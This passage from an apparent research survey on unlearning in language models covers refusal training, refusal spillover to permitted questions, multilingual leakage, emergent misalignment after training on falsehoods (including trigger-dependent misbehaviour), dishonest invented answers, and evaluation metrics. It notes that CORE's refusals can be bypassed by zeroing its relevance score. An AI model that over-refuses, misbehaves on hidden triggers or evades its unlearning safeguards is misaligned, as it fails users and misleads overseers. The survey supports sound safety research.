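Replay adds between 5 and 11% to the training time, but reinforcement learning is slow. RULE took 21.2 hours for RWKU on four data-centre graphics cards, and even TOFU's 1% task took 1.8 hours. Plain refusal training on a set of similar size takes minutes. The extra time makes most sense when a developer needs refusals to hold for wordings that the training data don't cover.

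### Counting refusals directly

A model's accuracy on neighbouring questions could fall because it refuses them or because it answers them wrongly. To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues counted how often a model trained with JensUn refused. They asked it each of the 400 retain-set questions in its original form and in nine rephrasings, for 4,000 replies in total.

The exact training target, "No idea", never appeared. Refusals in other words made up 3.4% of the replies, and another 0.8% repeated fragments of a refusal, which brings the total to 4.2%. The rate varied with the subject:

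| Subject of the neighbouring questions | Refusals and repeated fragments |
|---|---|
| Space missions (near the Challenger disaster) | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes (near Krakatoa) | 0.9% |
| Events similar to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Events similar to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

The overall rate was 4.2%, but the rate for one of the subjects was more than twice as high. The overall rate also understates the problem for users, because 11.8% of the questions got a refusal or a fragment in at least one wording.

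These figures probably understate the problem, because the model had trained on all 400 questions as examples to preserve. A fairer audit would use questions the model hadn't seen, grouped by subject and asked in several wordings. It should also include questions far from the target subject, because Yuan and colleagues found that refusals spread even to questions about general facts.

Even so, Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a model can avoid over-refusal without a special retain loss. Their comparison model, trained with the ordinary refusal loss and a Kullback–Leibler retain term, kept most of its accuracy on unseen neighbouring questions. When Yuan and colleagues used a similar retain term with DPO, their model's usefulness fell to zero. Singh and colleagues' model may have done better because their data had four retain questions for every forget question, or because their learning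 rate was less than a third of the one Yuan and colleagues used on TOFU. No one has varied these factors separately.

### Asking in another language

A user can also reword a question by translating it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught TOFU's invented author biographies to the model Qwen2.5-7B in one language, then used DPO to train it to refuse in each of the five languages. The forget set was 1% of the authors, and they repeated the experiment with five different forget sets.

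The table shows how well the model could still answer when asked in the language it had learned the facts in. The score, out of 100, reflects how often another model judged that the reply meant the same as the true answer.

| Language in which the model learned the facts | Before unlearning | After refusals in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
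| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Refusal training worked almost completely in the language the model had learned the facts in, and much less well across languages. Refusals in English roughly halved the scores for facts learned in German or Turkish, which share the English alphabet, but had no effect on the scores for facts learned in Chinese. Some smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the drop from 93 to 77 after training in Turkish has a margin of error of 13 points. Xiang and colleagues found similar patterns with a second model, Gemma2-9B, and with gradient ascent and NPO. Scores on the retain set changed very little, so at this scale the refusals did not spread noticeably to other authors.

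Before unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about them in English, yet training it to refuse in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model often interprets a question correctly and retrieves the fact, but can't express the answer in the question's language.

Another experiment supports this. A model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on German questions when it replied in German, and 61 points higher when told to reply in English. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between pairs of languages with larger gains of this kind (the correlation was 0.50). The gains were measured before unlearning, so they don't show that the same prompt would defeat a refusal, but they do suggest that a test should mix languages within a single prompt as well as translate the questions.

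For a benchmark, a developer knows which language the facts were in and can train refusals in that language. A deployed model's training data may describe the same person in several languages, so on this evidence the safest course is to train refusals in every language in which the original model can answer questions about the target.

### Adjusting the refusals at the time of use

All of these methods fix the boundary during training. Another option is to set the strength of the refusal as each question arrives. Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, do this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained a model to refuse 16 groups of requests, one group after another. Twelve groups came from a safety benchmark with categories such as weapons and violence, and the other four covered kinds of objects that the model should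 no longer identify.

Standard methods that keep retraining the component between the image encoder and the language model caused severe over-refusal. By the end of the sequence, models trained this way answered only 9 to 43% of the questions they should still have answered. For example, a model that had learned to refuse requests about violent images might refuse to classify a harmless picture because it looked vaguely similar to a violent one.

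Their own method, CORE, leaves the original model unchanged and adds small modules that alter the image's representation before it reaches the language model. The modules train only on requests to refuse, with no retain set, so left alone they push the model towards refusing almost everything. CORE therefore estimates how closely each new image and question resemble the concepts to be forgotten, giving a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and scales the modules' effect accordingly:

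$$\text{representation used} = \text{original representation} + r \times \text{change made by the modules}$$

The modules act at nearly full strength when a request closely matches a forgotten concept, but $r$ is low when the request has little to do with those concepts, so the model behaves much as it did originally.

This scaling accounts for nearly all of the method's selectivity. After all 16 groups, the model with scaling answered 92.9% of the questions it should answer, compared with 7.7% without scaling. The share of forget requests that received a suitable refusal hardly changed, at 86.2% with scaling and 85.4% without. The modules therefore don't need to learn a precise boundary between questions to refuse and questions to answer, because the relevance score supplies it.

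A request that disguises a forbidden concept well enough to lower the relevance score $r$ would weaken the refusal, though Jin, Han and Kim didn't test this. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can bypass the refusal more easily by setting $r$ to zero, which restores the original model exactly because its weights are frozen.

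## What training on wrong answers does to other knowledge

The effects of training on wrong answers can spread beyond the target, as refusals do, but they are harder to notice because only someone who knows the subject can recognise a false answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared seven unlearning methods on the famous people in the RWKU benchmark, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Three teach false content: ordinary training on invented biographies, DPO with invented biographies as the preferred text, and AltPO, which pairs false answers with true ones. Two teach refusals, and the other two, gradient ascent and NPO, only make the true text less likely.

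### Retain cost

Almost any training will make a model forget if it does enough damage. Ye and colleagues therefore measure damage relative to forgetting, in a ratio they call retain cost:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the accuracy lost on questions about the target, and $\Delta_r$ is the accuracy lost on questions the model should still answer. Llama 3 started at 0.92 on both. After plain refusal training, its accuracy fell by 0.406 on the target questions and 0.179 on the retained questions, so $\Delta_r/\Delta_f$ was 0.44. After ordinary training on false passages, it fell by 0.299 and 0.389, a ratio of 1.30, which means the model lost more accuracy on the retained questions than on the target questions.

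| Training | Target accuracy, Llama 3 | Retained accuracy, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Plain refusals | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO with false passages | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
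| False passages, ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

(For DPO with refusals on Llama 3, Ye and colleagues print a cost of 0.54, but their accuracies give 0.49.)

A ratio can mislead when methods forget by very different amounts. AltPO and ordinary training on false passages left Llama 3 with the same retained accuracy, 0.53. AltPO's ratio is less than half as high only because it made the model forget more than twice as much. Comparing methods that reached a similar level of forgetting is safer. NPO lowered target accuracy to 0.35 and DPO with false passages lowered it to 0.37, but retained accuracy was 0.73 after NPO and 0.41 after DPO. That gap is strong evidence against using false passages, and it doesn't depend on the ratio.

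The retained questions in RWKU are about content close to the target, though Ye and colleagues describe them as testing unrelated knowledge. Lower scores on these questions therefore mostly reflect damage near the target. The paper's formulas for refusal training and for training on false passages also have no retain term to protect other knowledge. The comparison therefore shows how far the effects of each kind of training spread without that protection, and adding a good retain loss might narrow the gap.

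### Contradictions between false passages

Ye and colleagues blame much of the damage on the way developers write the false passages. A model that generates many false biographies of Stephen King independently may give his birthplace as Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Some conflicts are less obvious. If one passage changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, each may be plausible alone, but the two men could not belong to the same family.

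To see how such conflicts affect training, they computed a gradient for each passage and compared pairs of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Fewer than 10% of the pairs had a negative similarity when the passages were true, compared with nearly half when the passages were false.

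A short calculation shows how much this matters. If $n$ gradients $g_i$ each have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of $c$, the length of their mean is

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \right\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c}$$

For a batch of 16 passages with an average similarity of 0, which is about where the false passages were centred, the length is 0.25, so three-quarters of the push cancels out. With an average similarity of 0.694, the length is 0.84.

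The figure of 0.694 is what Ye and colleagues obtained after rebuilding the passages in three steps:

1. They extracted the checkable facts from the target's biography into a profile, such as birth date, birthplace, education and family.
2. A language model replaced each value with a false one, under instructions to keep the values compatible. A birthplace of Beijing, for example, requires China as the country.
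3. The model wrote 500 passages from the false profile, and a text-matching program checked each against it. Passages that failed went back for rewriting.

If the target were Ilse Varnholt, every passage would describe her mother as a pharmacist in the same inland town. Text matching can confirm the occupation and the town, but it is unlikely to detect that an aunt mentioned in only one passage couldn't have existed.

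Ye and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on mixtures of consistent and inconsistent passages. The last column of the table shows their formula applied to the results, starting from the original model's accuracies in the main comparison.

| Share of consistent passages | Target accuracy | Retained accuracy | TriviaQA score | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
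| 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

When the false passages were fully consistent, the model forgot much more, but its accuracy on the retained questions stayed at 0.57 and its TriviaQA score fell slightly. Contradictions are therefore a better explanation for the weak forgetting from false passages than for the damage to other knowledge. We would also expect this from the calculation, since gradients that cancel should weaken the training.

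Partly cleaned data did not help the model forget. Accuracy on the target content stayed at 0.51 even when 90% of passages were consistent. Accuracy on the retained content rose when 75% and 90% of passages were consistent, then fell back at 100%. Ye and colleagues treat this as fluctuation, and it is hard to say more from a single random seed.

The training settings may matter as much as the passages. With no consistent passages, the measured damage to retained knowledge is 0.80 in this experiment and 1.30 in the main comparison. That difference is larger than the improvement from cleaning the data, so 1.30 is a poor guide to what another developer should expect.

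### Overlap with neighbouring facts

Learning new facts may damage neighbouring content even when those facts are true and don't contradict what the model already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on previously known facts outside the fine-tuning data first reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

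To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million invented places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss grew in steps from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

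Kaplan and colleagues model the stored facts as a memory in which each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. When the model learns the answer $a_j$ for a new subject $x_j$, its score for answer $y$ on an old subject $x_h$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},\,k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece also rises when the question is about Milan. A random identifier has little in common with Milan, so the rise is small.

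The same reasoning applies to a false biography. Training a model on a passage that says Stephen King was born in Beijing would also make it more likely to give Beijing as the birthplace of other novelists, and the effect would be larger for novelists who resemble King more. Consistent passages would all shift the model's answers in the same direction, so the model would forget the target better but still lose knowledge of its neighbours, which is the pattern Ye and colleagues found. This explanation is an inference, because Kaplan and colleagues taught new facts rather than overwriting old ones.

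The best remedy tested was self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy made early in training. It reduced the drop on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. In unlearning, a developer can't apply this penalty to the forget set, because the frozen copy would predict the true answers. The nearest equivalent is a Kullback–Leibler retain loss on neighbouring examples.

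Kaplan and colleagues also protected old facts by training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information between words. But the model then learned only 1% of the new facts, so this method would be poorly suited to teaching false ones. It may also fail to protect neighbouring facts, since Ye and colleagues saw heavy damage even though they placed all their trainable LoRA weights in the attention layers.

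### Hallucination on unrelated questions

Ye and colleagues suspect that training a model on false content also teaches it to make things up more generally, which they call *hallucination spillover*. They tested for this with HaluEval, a collection of general requests and ChatGPT replies in which people have marked the hallucinations. The table shows the share of answers that were not hallucinated.

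| Training | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Plain refusals | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| AltPO | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| DPO with false passages | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| False passages, ordinary loss | 0.38 | 0.71 |

On Llama 3, all three methods that teach false content lowered the share sharply, while refusal training raised it. The rise is probably not a gain in truthfulness, because a model that refuses too often has fewer chances to hallucinate, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this raises the score on the test. It is fairer to compare the false-content methods with the original model or with NPO, and they still look much worse.

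The contrast is weaker on Mistral, where refusals also lowered the share. Ordinary training on false passages and DPO with refusals left it at nearly the same value, 0.71 and 0.72. But the false passages hardly made Mistral forget, since target accuracy fell only from 0.80 to 0.65. Whatever limited the forgetting may also have limited their effect on other knowledge.

To allow for such differences, Ye and colleagues divide the fall in this share by the accuracy lost on the target, and call the result *hallucination cost*. On Mistral, it is 0.11 for plain refusals, 0.43 for DPO with refusals, 0.49 for AltPO, 0.77 for ordinary training on false passages and 0.97 for DPO with false passages. On Llama 3, it is 0.40 for AltPO. For ordinary training on false passages, they print 1.24, but the accuracies they report give 1.09.

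Llama 3's lower scores on general requests suggest an effect beyond overlap between similar subjects, which should do little damage there. But we can't tell from a lower score whether the model has picked up a habit of inventing answers or lost the knowledge to answer correctly. The HaluEval comparison also covers only the seven original methods. We don't know whether consistent passages would reduce the spillover.

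These results are hard to reconcile with AltPO's results on TOFU, where it preserved general usefulness. Training on retain-set examples, which RWKU doesn't include, may explain much of the difference. TOFU's usefulness score also doesn't measure hallucination on open-ended requests. A developer who trains on false answers should test for this hallucination regardless of the usefulness score.

### Broader misbehaviour after training on falsehoods

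A model trained on wrong answers in one subject can start to give malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on sets of 6,000 incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and every set produced the effect. One model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

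Much of that training data was harmful in itself, unlike a false answer used for unlearning, such as a wrong occupation for a novelist's mother. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) came closer to unlearning by using harmless falsehoods about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the false answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. When the false answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned higher probability to the true answers.

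Next they changed one fact at a time, for 12 recent news events. To measure how firmly a model still held the true version, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and scores how true a statement appears to it:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated prompts}}$$

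A value near zero or below means the false version has replaced the true one. Across the 12 facts, models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned replies, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

Misalignment also depended on how the training data presented the falsehood. To generate the false answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues either instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, or gave it a description of a world in which the fact was true, including the consequences. They then fine-tuned on the answers without these instructions. The answers based on a described world led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Automated filters did not detect the problem, flagging at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false datasets as harmful.

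This result is a concern for incorrect-label construction, which often leaves the true answer in the weights and so may create the same mismatch that is associated with misalignment. But the set-up differs from unlearning in several ways. The training data contained only false answers, with no retain set. The most extreme answers were absurd, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas AltPO uses plausible alternatives. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO, and they note that training a model to withhold information may have different effects. They also studied facts about which the model was confident, whereas a model has little confidence about someone mentioned on a single web page.

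It is also unclear whether training on more obvious falsehoods does more harm. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because their scoring excluded absurd replies as incoherent, and the obviously wrong advice produced more of them.

Correct examples reduce misalignment but may not remove it. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the computer code was wrong. A misaligned model also recovered almost completely after 35 training steps on correct code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust such recoveries. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% about fish contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned replies to the standard questions.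 When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the replies were misaligned.

A retain set could hide misbehaviour in the same way, so that it appears only when a prompt resembles the forget set. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also found that models misbehaved more on prompts whose internal representations were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. A safety check after unlearning should therefore add open-ended questions on subjects near the target to the standard set.

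*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the only one of these studies that used unlearning, and it removed refusals instead of teaching them. Models that unlearned their refusals in one domain became misaligned in others. Adding a small retain set from the affected domains largely restored their behaviour. Nobody has yet tested whether models trained with AltPO or false biographies also become misaligned in other domains.

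### The argument over plausible falsehoods

Given these risks, a developer needs a good reason to prefer false answers to refusals. Mekala and colleagues argue that a model should be able to write a sensible reply about a person it has never encountered, even if it has to invent the content. Nonsensical replies make the model less useful and may reveal that information has been removed. They used a classifier to score how much each reply resembled gibberish, then tested whether the scores differed between the unlearned model and the retain model. On TOFU's 10% task, AltPO's scores did not differ significantly from the retain model's (p = 0.92), but the scores for NPO and for DPO with refusals did, both with p-values close to zero.

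Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend made-up answers as an expected result of deletion when the retain model would also make things up, because they judge unlearning only by how well it matches that model. In their view, a developer who wants the model to abstain has a different goal and should call it something else. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats false answers as acceptable when the retain model would also give them.

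This defence applies to a model that invents answers because it lacks the facts, not to one trained to invent them while it still has the facts. Yoon, Jun and No class training on false replacements as knowledge editing, not unlearning. They also point out that a retrained model may answer correctly if the same fact appears elsewhere in its data, in which case a false answer would make the unlearned model less like the retrained one. The defence also doesn't excuse lost accuracy on other topics, because a model retrained without Varnholt's biography should be about as accurate as the original on other novelists and on general requests.

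Training a model to give false answers also raises an honesty objection, even if the errors never spread to its other knowledge. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should consistently acknowledge what it no longer knows. They count invented substitutes as dishonest and consider them more misleading to users than a plain statement of uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model unlearned with RMU made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe risks to the heart. Unlike a user who is told "I don't know", someone who reads a fluent false description has no reason to look elsewhere.

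Gu and colleagues also count saying "I don't know" as dishonest when the model still knows the answer. One model trained with refusals and the answer-preservation loss often declined to answer questions about hazardous biology, yet still answered many questions correctly in a multiple-choice test. They call this masked knowledge rather than honest ignorance.

Training on consistent false passages makes a model forget better, and coherent stories seem to cause less misalignment, but a coherent falsehood also affects more of the model's other answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents consistent with one detailed false account. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated requests. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived challenges,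 including when the model was told that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles.

The models also used the false facts they had learned when doing other tasks. After training on documents that gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F, a model used the wrong figure in tasks such as writing software for an oven. Details from a false biography could also appear in a reading list, a family tree or a summary of someone's career. A developer who trains a model on a false biography should test it on tasks that use the false facts, as well as on direct questions about them.

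## Scoring the answers the model gives after training

A single score can make a bad result look good. If the only measure is whether the reply contains the true answer, a model that answers every question about the forget set with "always always always" scores as well as one that declines politely. Some measures score the reply the model writes, while others use the probabilities the model assigns to answers written in advance. A developer needs both kinds, because refusal training can change the replies while leaving many of the probabilities almost unchanged.

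### One question, six models

Suppose the true answer on file is "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a lighthouse." The most common measure of a reply is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that also appear in the reply in the same order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence of words}}{\text{length of the true answer}}$$

The sequence may have gaps. "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a bakery" shares five of the six words, so it scores 0.83.

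For probabilities, the simplest measure is the length-normalised probability of the true answer. Maini and colleagues add the *truth ratio*, which compares false answers with the true one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} p_\theta(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{p_\theta(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a rewording of the true answer, and $A$ is a set of five false answers built on the same template. The ratio uses a rewording because training on the original wording may have inflated that wording's probability. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones, and a ratio near 1 means that it assigns them similar probabilities.

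For Varnholt, the reworded answer might be "The mother of Ilse Varnholt looked after a lighthouse", and the false answers might end in "bakery" or "school" instead of "lighthouse". The table shows six models' scores on this question, calculated from invented probabilities. For simplicity, the probability column also uses the reworded answer.

| Model and its reply | ROUGE-L recall | Probability of true answer | Truth ratio | Reply implies the true answer | Reply contains a refusal phrase |
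|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a lighthouse." | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| Refusing: "I don't know." | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.61 | No | Yes |
| False answer: "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a bakery." | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.25 | No | No |
| Gibberish: "always always always" | 0.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | No | No |
| Partial leak: "She looked after a light for ships." | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.77 | Probably not | No |
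| Retain model: "Ilse Varnholt's mother was a teacher." | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.05 | No | No |

The original model gives each of the eight shared words a probability of 0.9, "lighthouse" 0.8 and each false ending 0.01. The refusing model gives the same probabilities, except for the first word, which gets 0.01. The false-answer model gives "lighthouse" 0.02 and each false ending 0.15, while the retain model gives "lighthouse" 0.02 and each false ending 0.03. The leaking model gives each shared word 0.5, "lighthouse" 0.1 and each false ending 0.01. The gibberish model gives every word 0.001.

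ROUGE ranks these replies badly. The false answer scores close to the truth because it copies the wording, and the partial leak scores much lower although it gives away most of the secret. In another example, from Yuan and colleagues, an unlearned model said that an author had published five novels instead of nine, which changes only one word in eight. The target score should also be above zero, because when they scored a retain model on authors it had never seen, its replies still had an average overlap of 0.41 with the true answers. Recall also ignores anything that follows the right words, so a reply that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then kept repeating "work" got a perfect score.

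Real leaks can score low on probability too. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained with NPO which language an invented author writes in. It correctly replied, "She mainly writes in English", yet the ROUGE score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Training had made the original wording improbable, but the model still gave the same fact in different words.

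### Entailment, repetition and combined scores

An entailment score does not depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues use a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and report the share of replies that imply the true answer. This would catch the leak about English. But the score treats refusals, false answers and gibberish alike, because none of them implies the true answer. It would usually treat a hint that stops short of the full fact the same way.

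To detect repetition, they use token entropy:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_{w} f(w)\log_2 f(w)}{\log_2 n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $f(w)$ is the share of them that are the token $w$. A reply that repeats one token scores 0, and one that never repeats itself scores 1. They apply this only to questions that the model should still answer, so it doesn't penalise gibberish about the forget set.

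Their forgetting score, called forget efficacy, is 1 minus the plain average of five measures: ROUGE, probability, truth ratio, entailment, and similarity in meaning to the original model's reply. A refusal brings ROUGE, entailment and similarity to about zero, which limits the average to about 0.4. A model that always refuses therefore scores at least about 0.6, even if training hasn't changed its probabilities. This makes the scores of about 0.8 for refusal training in their experiments weak evidence about what information remains in the model.

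Readers also need to check which truth ratio a paper uses. Maini and colleagues report $R$. Li, Wang and colleagues report $\max(0, 1-R)$, so lower is better on the forget set. Yuan and colleagues use $1-\min(R, 1/R)$, which also penalises a model for favouring false answers. A fourth version is $1/(1+R)$, where a higher value means more knowledge. On these four versions, in that order, the refusing model above would score 0.61, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.62, and the false-answer model would score 1.25, 0, 0.20 and 0.44.

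### Forget quality

TOFU's main measure of forgetting compares truth ratios across the whole forget set. Maini and colleagues compute $R$ for every question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution. Let $F(r)$ be the share of questions with a truth ratio of $r$ or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two models:

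$$D = \max_r \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retain}}(r)\right|$$

*Forget quality* is the p-value for this gap. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out the full series, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a short approximation for a forget set of $n$ questions:

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Against the 0.05 threshold, the same gap can pass or fail depending on how many questions there are:

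| TOFU task | Questions | Forget quality when $D$ = 0.2 | Smallest gap that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | about 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | about 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | about 0.10 |

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also notes that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, so a developer should report $D$ as well. On the 10% task, the forget quality scores of 0.74 for AltPO and 0.37 for DPO with refusals correspond to $D$ values of only about 0.05 and 0.06.

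A refusing model can fail this test without ever revealing a fact, because forget quality directly measures the model's preference for true answers over false ones, which a refusal hides. In the example, refusal training makes the opening word "The" much less likely, but it does so equally for the true and false answers, so the ratio stays at 0.61. The retain model has no information favoring a lighthouse over a bakery, so its ratio is near 1. For the same reason, it mostly invents answers instead of refusing, as Yuan and colleagues found.

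The results fit this explanation. Maini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with plain refusals on the 1% task, and forget quality never rose above 0.01. Doubling the training to ten passes didn't raise it above 0.05. Mekala and colleagues used DPO with refusals, which also lowers the probability of the true answer, and it passed on all three tasks. The failure therefore comes from a loss that doesn't lower that probability, not from refusal itself.

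*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that forget quality can also improve when a model has not forgotten the answers. After gradient ascent on the 1% task, the score rose from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, yet the model still recited the original answers word for word. When the researchers replaced the reworded answers with the originals, the score fell to −31.05. All three scores are far below the 0.05 line, so the model failed the test each time, but a reader could mistake the improvement for partial forgetting.

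Their alternative, FADE, uses no prepared answers. It samples 100 replies per question from each model and measures how much less probable the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{retain}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid q)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x\mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{unlearned}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x\mid q)}{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid q)}\right]$$

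A FADE score of zero means that the unlearned model and the retain model respond alike. Many of the unlearning methods that Cho and colleagues tested left the model further from the retain model than it was before unlearning. Refusals will score badly if the retain model makes up answers, because such a model assigns a low probability to "I don't know". FADE suits a developer who wants to match the retain model, but it gives little information about whether a refusing model withholds what it was meant to forget.

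### Model utility

TOFU's *model utility* measures the knowledge that should survive. It combines ROUGE, probability and truth ratio on three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. On the last two, the probability is the true answer's share among several multiple-choice options. The truth ratio enters as $\max(0, 1-R)$, so that higher is better throughout. Maini and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers $s_i$:

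$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

Suppose the three truth-ratio scores are 0.39, as they are for the original model in the example, and the other six are 0.95. Model utility is then 9 / (3/0.39 + 6/0.95), or 0.64. If the model starts refusing questions about the remaining authors, and ROUGE on that set falls to 0.05, model utility falls to 0.27. A plain average would fall only from 0.76 to 0.66.

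The example also shows why a healthy model doesn't score close to 1. Llama 2 has a model utility of 0.62 before unlearning, so developers should compare an unlearned model with that figure. None of the nine numbers involves the forget set, so model utility can stay high while replies about the forgotten authors turn to nonsense.

### Plausible replies and tell-tale gibberish

The plausibility score and the gibberish test from the AltPO experiments fill that gap. Mekala and colleagues call them forget utility and cleanness indistinguishability. An invented occupation counts as plausible, but a reply that changes the author's name doesn't. The gibberish test is another Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with the retain model. Mekala and colleagues also tried scoring replies by how predictable they were to another language model, but endless repetition scored well because it is highly predictable.

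The two measures can give conflicting results. On TOFU's 1% task, the judge accepted every reply from the model trained with DPO on refusals, yet the gibberish test gave a p-value of 0.0000066. The classifier probably scores short stock refusals differently from the full sentences that a retain model writes, so even sensible refusals stand out. Both measures also need to be paired with a measure of forgetting, because the original model, which has forgotten nothing, gives plausible replies too. Refusals can also reveal what a developer removed, as Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

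### Recognising a refusal

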